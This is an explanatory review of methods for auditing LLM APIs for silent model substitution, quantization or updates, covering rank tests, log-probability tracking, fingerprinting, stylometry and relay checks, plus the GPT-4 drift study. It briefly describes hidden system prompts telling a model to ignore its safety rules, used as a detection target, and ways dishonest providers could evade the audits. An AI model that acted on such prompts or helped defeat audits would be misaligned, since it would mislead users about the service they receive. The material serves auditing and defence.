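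In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies served four Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so they could generate genuine answers themselves. They accepted both full precision and 16-bit precision as genuine, ran each test ten times, and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the runs found a difference. They flagged 11 of the 31, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. These were all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint at Microsoft's Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. (Liang co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses.)

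A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why. By this measure, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But Perplexity's answers were also less varied than Meta's. It named the same publisher and year in all three continuations of a passage about a book on horror films. A lower temperature could cause this without any change to the weights.

### One answer per prompt

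A provider that recognises test queries can treat them differently, and repeated prompts may reveal a test because few people ask a chatbot the same question ten times. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore send each prompt to the service only once and take their prompts from real conversations.

For each of 100 prompts, the tester also generates 100 answers on their own computer with the genuine weights. The software then scores every answer, including the service's. It finds each token's position in the genuine model's list of likely next tokens (1 for the most likely, 2 for the second most likely and so on), takes the logarithm, and averages over the answer. Finally, the tester finds where the service's answer ranks among the 100 local ones, as a fraction between 0 and 1.

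If the service runs the genuine model, all 101 answers come from the same distribution, so the service's answer is equally likely to have any rank when the answers are ordered by score. The software breaks ties at random. Over many prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute tends to produce words that are less likely under the genuine model, so its ranks cluster near 1. A lower temperature would make the ranks cluster near 0.

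The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the ranks are. It puts the *n* ranks in ascending order and compares each one, $r_i$, with the value $u_i$ that it would have if the ranks were perfectly even:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - u_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}, \qquad u_i = \frac{i - 0.5}{n}$$

With four prompts, perfectly even ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.15, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give a statistic of 0.02, while 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61.

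Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent anything from none to all of their requests to a quantized copy, and averaged the hit rate over that range. A useless test would average about 5%. Both tests in the table used 100 requests to the service.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
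| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |

The rank test was better at detecting hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, with averages of 86% to 90%. Adding such a prompt is a configuration change, so this test too can respond to changes that do not alter the model's weights.

On live services, the rank test found a difference in 96% and 99% of runs for Llama 3.2 3B at two providers, Nebius and Novita. When the researchers ran genuine models on a different type of chip, it found one in only 6% to 9% of runs. The MMD test flagged a Mistral model at Hugging Face in every run, while the rank test usually passed it. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place, so hardly any positions matched. Once the researchers put the space back, the MMD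 test flagged the model in only 21% of runs.

The rank test works only for models whose weights are public, not for GPT or Claude, because the tester has to run their own copy of the model.

### The sceptical review

Cai and colleagues tested the available methods in 2025, with discouraging results. They trained four kinds of text classifier to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 training examples for each version. Accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing.

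The MMD test did little better. For smaller models, its hit rate was below 20% even when the 8-bit copy generated every answer. It worked better for larger models, but a provider could defeat it by using the copy for only some requests. If the copy generated 20% of the answers, the hit rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate.

Benchmark scores barely differed between the original model and its 8-bit copy. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and the copy scored 77.8%. Comparing answers word for word would flag every provider, including any running the original model, because the services' answers to 100 prompts never exactly matched those from a local copy, even with the temperature at zero.

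Log probabilities respond to small changes in the weights, but also to ordinary numerical noise. When Cai and colleagues ran identical weights on two types of chip and with different software, the values differed within the first few tokens. They called log probabilities the strongest software method, but not accurate enough, and useless when a provider does not return them. They concluded that no software method could reliably expose a determined provider. They considered attestation, in which the hardware supplies evidence of what it ran, more promising.

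Some of these failures matter less than they seem to, because few users lose much by getting an 8-bit copy that scores almost the same as the original. But on a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B got 20.4% right and its 8-bit copy got 15.2%.

The review was also mostly about whether a service matches a reference model. Checking whether a service has changed since last week is easier, because last week's answers came from the same chips and software unless the provider replaced those too. Several later methods take advantage of this.

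### Tracking the probabilities of one token

The noise that troubled Cai and colleagues is less of a problem if the tester averages over it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the prompt is the single letter "x" and the answer is one token long. With that token, the service returns the log probabilities of up to 20 candidates. The tester repeats the request ten times before and ten times after a suspected change, averages each candidate's values, and takes the mean gap over all *n* candidates:

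$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{before}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{after}}\right|$$

Shuffling the 20 responses then gives a p-value, as in the MMD test.

A single token can reveal so much because its probability is measured directly, whereas text shows only which token the model happened to pick. Suppose a small update lowers one candidate's log probability from −1.20 to −1.26, so the model chooses it 28.4% of the time instead of 30.1%. A tester who counted how often the token appears would need about 10,500 answers from each side of the update to detect the change with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate. If the noise in each log probability has a standard deviation of 0.05, ten readings from each side put the gap at 2.7 standard errors, which is nearly as good and uses only one of the 20 candidates.

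The researchers built a benchmark of small changes to five open models, with 58 altered versions of each made by training it further, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They measured performance by the *AUC*, the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance. Log probability tracking reached 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for the MMD test. If the scores follow bell curves, 0.915 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9. Log probability tracking could detect a single step of training on a single example, and the deletion of about one weight in a thousand. The MMD test became reliable only when half the weights were deleted.

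The method was worse at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of extra training that uses fewer computing resources and changes the weights far less. In one small model, LoRA moved the weights hundreds or thousands of times less than ordinary training did in the same number of steps.

At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, sending the prompt once an hour costs $0.14 a year, while running one round of the MMD test's 25 prompts every hour would cost $146.

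The researchers followed 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They found none in the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself, but found one in OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. Nobody confirmed any of the 37. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier cases, two did not reply and two would not share details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. One of the 37 was probably trivial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the spelling of the tokens changed.

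The method's main limitation is that it needs log probabilities, which many endpoints don't return. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered the researchers (23%) returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. A change that only affects how answers end, such as one that makes them shorter, also may not show up in the first token.

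### Prompts that leave a model undecided

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from text alone by choosing prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. If the tie were exact, the two tokens would come up equally often at any temperature.

Suppose two tokens are tied and an update raises the first one's score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, its share rises to 51%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99%. For a prompt with a clear favourite, the same update would have no visible effect at a low temperature. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, the detectability of a small change grows without limit if there is a tie and shrinks to nothing otherwise.

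Rounding and varying server load make the scores imprecise enough to create exact ties, which should otherwise almost never occur. The same numerical noise that made log probabilities unreliable for Cai and colleagues therefore helps make this test possible.

To find such prompts, the tester sends random one-token inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeps any that produce two different answers. The tester then collects 50 reference answers for each of five prompts, and sends each prompt three more times at every check. If the two answers to each prompt are equally likely, an unchanged model will give three identical answers to a given prompt in a quarter of checks. It will do so for all five prompts in only about one check in a thousand.

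On an extended version of the benchmark of small changes, the new test had an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The MMD test had an AUC of only 0.61 at the same cost, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year. The new test's AUC was 0.87 even for models with a single step of extra training.

Chauvin and colleagues found suitable prompts for 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how long they searched. The endpoints mostly served cheap models because the study excluded any that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average. The test also requires seeing the first token the model writes, which is impossible when a provider hides the model's reasoning.

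An earlier trial monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One has a documented cause. According to its public changelog, the provider Together AI began redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion on 29 January 2026. Software that kept using the old name would have received answers from the new model.

A test this sensitive can also respond to new chips, new software or a slightly different system prompt. It is good at showing that something has changed, but the change may not matter to anyone.

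### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to ignore such differences and detect only a different model. Their test uses obscure facts, such as the boiling point of a little-known chemical. Every model answers questions about common facts correctly, while even a single model's answers about the most obscure facts vary. The test therefore uses questions in between, which one model keeps answering the same way but other models often answer differently. The repeated answer doesn't have to be correct.

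In an experiment with four models, each model repeated its own answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, while the other three matched those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

The tester first has the genuine model propose obscure facts with numerical answers. The tester asks for each fact again under different settings, keeps those with stable answers, and then measures how often the genuine model still contradicts itself. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this left 224 questions and a self-disagreement rate of 1.3%, or about three questions. Since three could be a lucky result, the test uses a cautious upper limit for the true rate, which works out at about 4.4%. It then asks the service the same questions. If the service disagrees on *k* of *n* questions, the p-value is the probability of at least that many disagreements at the upper limit $p_0$:

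$$p = \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p_0^{\,j}\,(1-p_0)^{n-j}$$

With these numbers, the service fails if it disagrees on 16 or more questions.

Among 16 models, the test detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class, and it raised no false alarms. It missed 13 of the 85 in which the replacement was more expensive, probably because a stronger model can answer most of the questions a weaker one can. A check costs $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, not counting the cost of preparing the questions.

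Fang and colleagues then changed the system prompt, the temperature and the documents supplied with each question, as a business that builds on a model might do. Their test still detected all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 trials with the genuine model. The MMD test also detected all 60 but raised an alarm in 29 of the 30 trials. Fang and colleagues count these as false alarms because the model was genuine. But the answers had changed, so the MMD test was right if the question is whether the service is the same as before.

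The knowledge test has the opposite weakness. It flagged none of nine services that ran quantized copies, because quantization hardly affects which facts a model repeats.

A statistical test can also show that a company's own service has changed. Fang and colleagues prepared questions in March 2026 and repeated them on 11 endpoints in September. Ten still matched, but the eleventh, the Chinese model GLM-5, contradicted 16.5% of its earlier answers, up from 4.2%. A change that large is hard to attribute to chance, though the test cannot identify its cause.

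### Honest services that differ

Providers choose their own temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repeating words, often without documenting them. A tester who treats only one setup as genuine will accuse honest providers, but accepting every reasonable setup may let dishonest ones go undetected.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of the MMD test and the rank test so that 16 to 18 legitimate setups would pass. Neither test then ever detected a provider that sent 10% of 200 requests to another model. The researchers work at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, and they had adapted both tests themselves and were comparing them with their own, so independent confirmation would be useful. But the result agrees with what Cai and colleagues found for partial substitution.

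Their own method rests on a difference between the two situations. An unusual setting affects all of a service's answers, whereas a provider that substitutes 10% of the time leaves most answers normal and makes a few very odd. The tester runs the genuine model on each answer and calculates how surprising the text is to that model, compared with what the model would expect of its own writing:

$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

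Here $s_t$ is how surprising token *t* was, $H_t$ is the surprise expected under the model's probabilities, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. The software picks the temperature *T* at which the batch's average score is zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. The test failed if the count out of 200 answers exceeded a limit, which ranged from five to eight depending on the model and the kind of request.

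With 200 requests, this method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. On 26 honest endpoints, its false alarm rate never exceeded 7%. That rate depended on knowing which setups honest providers use. When the researchers left repetition penalties out of their list of legitimate setups, the method flagged one model's own developer 27% of the time.

The hardest substitute to detect was the previous version of the same model. In long answers from one service running that version, the test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the older version wrote a quarter of the answers. The test also failed to flag 4-bit copies when answers were short. Like the rank test, it works only for models whose weights are public.

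### What each test requires

The table shows what a tester needs for a single check. It leaves out preparation, such as collecting reference answers or finding suitable prompts.

| Test | Access needed | Requests to the service | Smallest change detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test | API, plus genuine or earlier answers | 250 | A 4-bit copy, or one pass of extra training about half the time |
| Rank test | API and the model's weights | 100 | A 4-bit copy, if it writes most of the answers |
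| Log probability tracking | API that returns log probabilities | 10 | One step of extra training |
| Undecided prompts | API with temperature control and a visible first token | 15 | One step of extra training |
| Knowledge test | Genuine service once, then any interface | About 10 to 70, with ten questions in each | A different model, but not a quantized copy |
| API-TAIL | API and the model's weights | 200 | Another model writing 10% of the answers |

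Fifteen one-token answers can now reveal a change far smaller than the switch to an 8-bit copy, which Cai and colleagues' classifiers missed. Their complaint that text alone requires many queries and misses subtle changes therefore no longer holds in general. Their warning about determined providers still stands. Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knew how it worked, and Fang and colleagues rule out any guarantee of detecting a change if the provider recognises every test question. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence that the model has changed than a passed test is that it hasn't.

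A developer with an API key and some programming skill could run the test with undecided prompts for a few dollars a year, or the MMD test with saved answers. But both tests check only the API, so they would miss changes like those to Claude Code in spring 2026.

Someone with only a chat window could run only the knowledge test, by pasting in the questions. Fang and colleagues tried this in three coding assistants, including Claude Code and Codex, and got no false alarms in four trials, but they did not test whether it would detect a substituted model in those assistants. The user would still need someone to prepare the questions using the genuine model. As in the home test, each batch of questions should go into a new conversation to avoid false alarms.

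Even then, the knowledge test would probably have missed most of the nine confirmed changes, because few involved different weights and because questions about boiling points would not have triggered ChatGPT's safety routing. It would have been most likely to catch the rerouting of Codex requests to GPT-5.2.

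## Can a model be recognised from its writing?

The tests in the previous section can show that a service's answers have changed, but most cannot identify the model that now writes the answers. *Stylometry*, which identifies an author by measurable features of the writing, sometimes can. Because it needs only text, it works on answers copied from a chat window.

Researchers send the same prompts to a set of models. They turn each answer into numbers, for example by counting words, short runs of characters, headings and sentence lengths, or by using a neural network. A program called a *classifier* learns which numbers go with which model. The researchers then test it on answers to prompts that were not used in training.

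Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell apart answers written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, used 10,000 for training and tested the classifier on the rest. From a single answer, it named the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The subject of the prompts mattered little. In a similar experiment with four small open models, classifiers trained on one collection of prompts scored at least 88% on three others.

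### What gives a model away

To find out what makes a model's style recognisable, Sun and colleagues removed or altered parts of the answers and trained a new classifier on the changed text.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy among five models |
|---|---|
| Complete answers | 97.1% |
| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting alone, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
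| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Most of the information that identifies a model is in its choice of words. GPT-4o favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on", and used "the", "and" and "of" much less than the other models. A simple classifier using only single words and two-word phrases reached 85.5% accuracy.

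A paraphrase or translation replaces the original wording, so those results must reflect something else, such as which points a model makes and how much detail it gives. However, the researchers retrained the classifier each time, so the figures show only that identifying information remains after rewriting. A classifier trained on ordinary answers might still fail on paraphrased ones.

Style depends much less on the sampling settings. When the researchers used a classifier to tell apart one model's answers at five temperatures, its accuracy was only 37.9%, against 20% for guessing. If a provider changes only the temperature, such a classifier is therefore unlikely to mistake the output for a different model's, though some of the statistical tests might detect the change.

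### Choosing the questions

An investigator who can choose the questions needs far less training text. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built *LLMmap*, a tool for security testers that identifies the model inside an application from its answers to eight questions. They looked for questions that different models answer differently but each model answers in much the same way whatever its system prompt. Harmful requests work well because models refuse in different ways. Sentences that mix several languages also work well. The tool also asks who created the model, since even a false answer helps identify a model that gives it consistently.

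Pasquini and colleagues trained the classifier on 42 models, each in 75 simulated applications with different temperatures, system prompts and supporting documents. They then tested it with settings not used in training. The classifier identified the right model 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% of the time with three.

An application can hide its model from the tool, but doing so is awkward. In one simulation, the application looked for refusals and answers that mentioned a model or company, and replaced them with another model's answers. This cut the tool's accuracy by more than half, but choosing other kinds of questions largely restored it.

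In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models 40 questions that called for one-word answers, usually 30 times each. The questions, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, asked for things like a random number from 1 to 100, a favourite colour or a coin flip. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. When asked in English for a number up to 100, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and Qwen3-Max chose 42 every time.

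The fingerprint is the distribution of answers to each question. To compare two models' distributions *p* and *q*, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each lies from their average *m*:

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one model always answers "heads" and another answers "heads" half the time, the divergence is 0.31. The average divergence over all the questions was typically 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

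A tester can use this to check whether a service runs the model it names. When the threshold was set to make both errors equally common, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors (a d′ of about 2.9). A cheaper version, which used 240 requests and cost at most a few cents, had an error rate of 9.5%.

Real substitutes may be harder to catch, because fewer than one in ten of the impostor comparisons involved two models from the same family. The test also needs an API that lets the tester turn reasoning off. It is much better at verifying a claimed model than at identifying an unknown one. When Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its closest match, the family was correct only 59.5% of the time.

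### Detecting a change without naming the model

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, used features of style to ask a simpler question, which was whether two batches of text came from the same model. They measured word count, the share of long words, variety of vocabulary and emotional tone. They also used *psycholinguistic* scores, which rate how analytical or self-assured a text sounds from the words in it. For each feature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two batches' cumulative distributions:

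$$D = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|$$

If 70% of the old answers but only 10% of the new ones have fewer than 150 words, *D* is at least 0.6.

The researchers had five older OpenAI models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. Word count and the share of long words distinguished the models as well as more elaborate features did. Word count was also the most sensitive feature when they mixed texts from text-davinci-003 with texts from its replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. With 11,000 texts in each batch, it nearly always detected a difference of three percentage points in the share written by the newer model, but never a difference of two.

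Detecting a complete switch would take far fewer texts. For two batches of *n* texts, *D* must exceed about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ to be significant at the 5% level, which is 0.018 for 11,000 texts and 0.43 for 20. The results for mixtures imply that *D* was at least roughly 0.6 between the two models' unmixed texts, because the newer model's were about 2.7 times as long. Someone with 20 saved answers from each model could probably have detected the replacement just by counting words.

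But length and tone can also change while the model stays the same. In another experiment, Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 write 3,000 book reviews after adding a line to its system prompt telling it to ignore the statement that it was the "darkest and saddest LLM ever". The sample reviews looked ordinary, but the average sentiment score fell from 0.58 to 0.42. Replacing the line with one about the "brightest and happiest" model also lowered the score, to 0.48. The test correctly detected both configuration changes, but nobody could have identified the cause from the scores.

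### Close relatives and missing models

Methods that accurately distinguish models from different companies are less accurate on versions of the same model. Sun and colleagues' method was right only 59.8% of the time when choosing among four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, classified text from 12 models and found that most of the errors were between closely related models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. LLMmap was least accurate on Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, because it confused the model with a version that another company had trained further.

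Combining several answers can improve accuracy. Of the Qwen pairs, the classifier had the most trouble with the models of 14 and 32 billion weights, which it told apart 63.1% of the time from one answer. If its errors are independent and equally common for both models, a majority vote over 51 answers would be right about 97% of the time. But this works only if the classifier was trained on answers from both models, and a user who suspects a silent change rarely has labelled examples from the new one.

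An ordinary classifier must choose a model from its list, so collecting more answers doesn't help if the right model is missing. When Sun and colleagues left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Collecting 51 answers would only have made that wrong result look more certain.

Pasquini and colleagues added a separate check for answers unlike those of any known model, and it was right about 82% of the time. Their tool can also store a new model's fingerprint without retraining, but it recognised models added this way only 81.2% of the time. Training on every model has a drawback too, since *Beyond Via* (2026) found that accuracy declined as the number of models grew.

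The model missing from a classifier's training data is often a new version of a familiar one. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained classifiers on one version each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, then tested them on three later versions. The classifiers only had to name the model's family. The score for Sun and colleagues' method fell from 99.6% to 72.0% on the later versions, and to 65.3% when the kind of text also changed. An auditor who relied on this method could mistake an upgrade for a switch to another company's model.

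Ko and colleagues' method, ATLAS, did better, at 84.3% and 74.3%. It adapts a copy of a language model to each family and checks which copy gives the text's tokens the highest probabilities, with a limit on how much any one token can count. But it also has to choose from a list of families. With only GPT, Claude and Gemini to choose from, it attributed 85.2% of the texts by the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 to Claude, and 90.6% of those by DeepSeek V4 Pro to GPT. A relay that sold Claude but delivered Kimi would therefore usually pass this check.

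One model's writing may resemble another's because developers train models on other models' answers. ATLAS correctly identified the source for all six models that Ko and colleagues knew to have learned from GPT, Claude or Gemini. For Kimi and DeepSeek, the resemblance alone does not prove that they were trained this way.

### Models that pick up another model's style

A model that takes over a conversation picks up its style, which can also hide the substitution. Tian measured how much harder this makes the new model to detect.

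A dishonest relay can save money by switching to a cheaper model partway through a conversation. An API client resends the whole conversation with every message, so later messages cost more. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the input, and switching to a cheaper model after the fourth turn cut the bill by 52% to 61%.

Tian had the advertised model answer the first four turns and a substitute answer the fifth. A neural classifier then judged whether the fifth answer came from the advertised model, at a threshold that wrongly flagged about 6% to 10% of genuine answers. The table shows how often the classifier detected the substitute.

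| Advertised model | Substitute | In its own conversation | After taking over | After retraining the classifier on takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% | 55% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 92% | 96% |
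| GPT-6.1 Sol | MiniMax M3 | 68% | 45% | 57% |

For Haiku, at a false alarm rate of 8%, d′ fell from about 2.5 to 1.5. Retraining the classifier helped with DeepSeek, but barely with Haiku and not at all when MiniMax, which it had not been trained to recognise, took over from Sonnet. The drop in detectability was much smaller when Luna or DeepSeek took over from GPT-6.1 Sol, so not every takeover is hard to detect.

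To find the cause, Tian rewrote the earlier answers and kept the user's next question the same. Having another model restate the answers removed much of the effect. When a third model rewrote the same content in its own style, the substitute's reply moved towards that style. The substitute was therefore imitating how the earlier answers were written. The resemblance did not depend on copied sentences and was still there six turns later.

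This could also matter when a company switches models itself. In September 2025, for example, ChatGPT's safety router handled each message separately, so the replacement model could see the usual model's earlier answers. It may have imitated them, which would have made the switch harder to notice, but Tian did not test that case.

Long conversations can also make a genuine model look like a substitute. Tian asked models for random numbers, as Bruckner did, and compared the answers with references from fresh conversations. This test caught every substitute, even after a takeover. But in long conversations it also flagged the genuine Claude Sonnet 28% of the time and the genuine Gemma 27B every time, because the numbers they gave most often had changed. The MMD test did worse, rejecting all nine genuine models in at least 55% of trials. A version of the knowledge test with its own threshold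 was the exception, flagging genuine models 3% of the time and substitutes 97% of the time.

### Comparing answers to the same conversation

Tian's remedy, LINEUP, gives the reference answers the same history as the suspect one. At each turn it checks, the auditor sends the conversation so far to the official version of the advertised model, usually four times. A classifier scores how much each of the five answers resembles the advertised model. The relay's answer then gets a rank between 0 and 1:

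$$u = \frac{b + V(e+1)}{m+1}$$

Here *m* is the number of reference answers, *b* is how many of them score lower than the relay's answer, and *e* is how many tie with it. *V* is a random number between 0 and 1, which spreads the ranks evenly. If the relay is honest, its answer is one more answer from the same model, so every rank is equally likely. This holds even if the classifier is poor or the conversation has changed the model's style. Like the rank test in the previous section, LINEUP tests whether the ranks are evenly spread, but it doesn't need the model's weights.

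Suppose the relay's answer scores lower than all four references. Its rank is then somewhere between 0 and 0.2, which would happen by chance one time in five. A single turn therefore proves little, so LINEUP combines several:

$$F = -2\sum_t \ln u_t$$

An honest relay has a 5% chance of scoring above 15.5 over four turns. Four ranks of 0.1 give 18.4, which is enough to reject the relay, while four ranks of 0.5 give 5.5. A substitute whose answers always came last would be caught 25% of the time after one turn and about 96% of the time after four.

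In Tian's test with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, LINEUP detected 81% of the substitutes after four turns, with a false alarm rate of 5.6% (a d′ of about 2.5). Detection ranged from 57% when MiniMax replaced Sol to 97% when Luna or DeepSeek did. Checking four turns took 16 extra requests, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol. The check cannot be recognised at the relay, because it consists only of ordinary conversation, whereas a simple filter that Tian trained recognised 98% of the special questions used in other methods.

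Most of the benefit comes from using suitable references. An ordinary classifier did almost as well, detecting 77% of substitutes, when Tian set its threshold using genuine long conversations from the same period, which auditors rarely have. Tian also tested a version of LINEUP that compares neural summaries of the answers using MMD, which detected every substitute with a false alarm rate of 5%.

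The references must also be collected close to the time of the relay's answers. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days later, and LINEUP rejected 3 of 24 honest conversations. A relay can make detection harder by using the substitute only some of the time. When a relay used it for a quarter of the later turns, LINEUP detected the substitution in only about 35% of conversations after eight turns. An operator who knows how the classifier scores answers can also have the relay generate several and send the most convincing one. In tests on open models, choosing from eight answers lowered detection from 90% to 78%.

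LINEUP can check a relay against OpenAI or Anthropic, but it can't check those companies' own services the same way. If a company replaced a model everywhere, the reference answers would come from the new model too. Checking a chat app against the same company's API would not work well either, because the two can have different system prompts.

### Is the signal missing, or do readers miss it?

Writing from different companies' models clearly contains enough information to identify the model, and the evidence suggests that readers miss much of it. None of these studies asked people to name the model behind an answer, as the classifiers had to. The closest comparison is a study of whether people can tell human writing from machine writing. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell the two apart for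 any of six models. The classifiers that Ko and colleagues trained did so almost perfectly, though on different texts.

Readers and classifiers use different evidence. Wang and colleagues, whose specialists did much better than most people, found that human and machine text differed mainly in concreteness, cultural nuance and diversity. A reader has to understand a text to judge these, whereas a classifier can do well even when the text's words are shuffled. If "the" makes up 5% of one model's words and 4% of another's, a 200-word answer will contain about ten from the first model and eight from the second. Nobody would notice that difference, and it would prove nothing by itself, but a classifier can combine thousands of such small differences.

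Classifiers also learn from many labelled examples, which chatbot users don't get. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on 10,000 labelled answers from each model. When they trained one on only ten samples, it picked the right model out of four open models 40.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Close versions of one model are hard to tell apart by their writing. Even Cai and colleagues' trained classifiers could not tell an 8-bit copy from the original, so a reader has little chance of doing so from a few conversations.

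Some differences between models are easy to see, such as their use of headings, bold text and lists. Formatting alone was enough to identify the model 73% of the time. But a model that takes over a conversation tends to copy these features from the earlier model. Tian found that when one model replaced another from the same company, such as Haiku replacing Sonnet, formatting accounted for 63% of the shift towards the earlier model's style.

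## How often do real services differ from what their labels say?

The rate of silent changes differs so much between companies' own APIs, hosts of open models and relays that a single figure would be misleading. Some studies check whether a service matches its label, while others check whether it has changed since an earlier date.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known measurement dates from mid-2023, when many users were complaining about GPT-4. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the model's March and June versions.

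| What GPT-4 did | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised prime numbers | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Wrote code that ran exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Gave an opinion when asked survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answered sensitive questions | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Answered medical exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answered multi-step questions correctly through a search program | 1.2% | 37.8% |

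The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed with the many readers who took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had declined. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they argued that a model gains its abilities in a long and expensive first phase of training, which companies don't repeat for an update. Cheaper training afterwards shapes which of those abilities the model displays, so an update can change a model's behaviour a great deal while leaving its abilities much the same.

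The prime-number test shows how easy it is to confuse the two. All 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always "yes". When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version usually did the arithmetic. In one answer, the March version listed the possible divisors of 19,997 and stated that none divided it evenly, but showed no division.

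Suppose one model always answers "prime" and another always answers "composite". On 500 primes, they score 100% and 0%, which looks like a collapse in ability. On 500 primes and 500 composites, both score 50%. In signal detection theory, both have zero sensitivity and differ only in response bias. A test with only primes measures hits but not false alarms, so it can't distinguish a loss of ability from a change in bias.

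Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their test of prime numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June score is about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. The March score is too high for that, so the earlier version may have had some ability to tell primes from composites. Narayanan and Kapoor found no such ability, possibly because they left out composites with small factors, which are easier to recognise.

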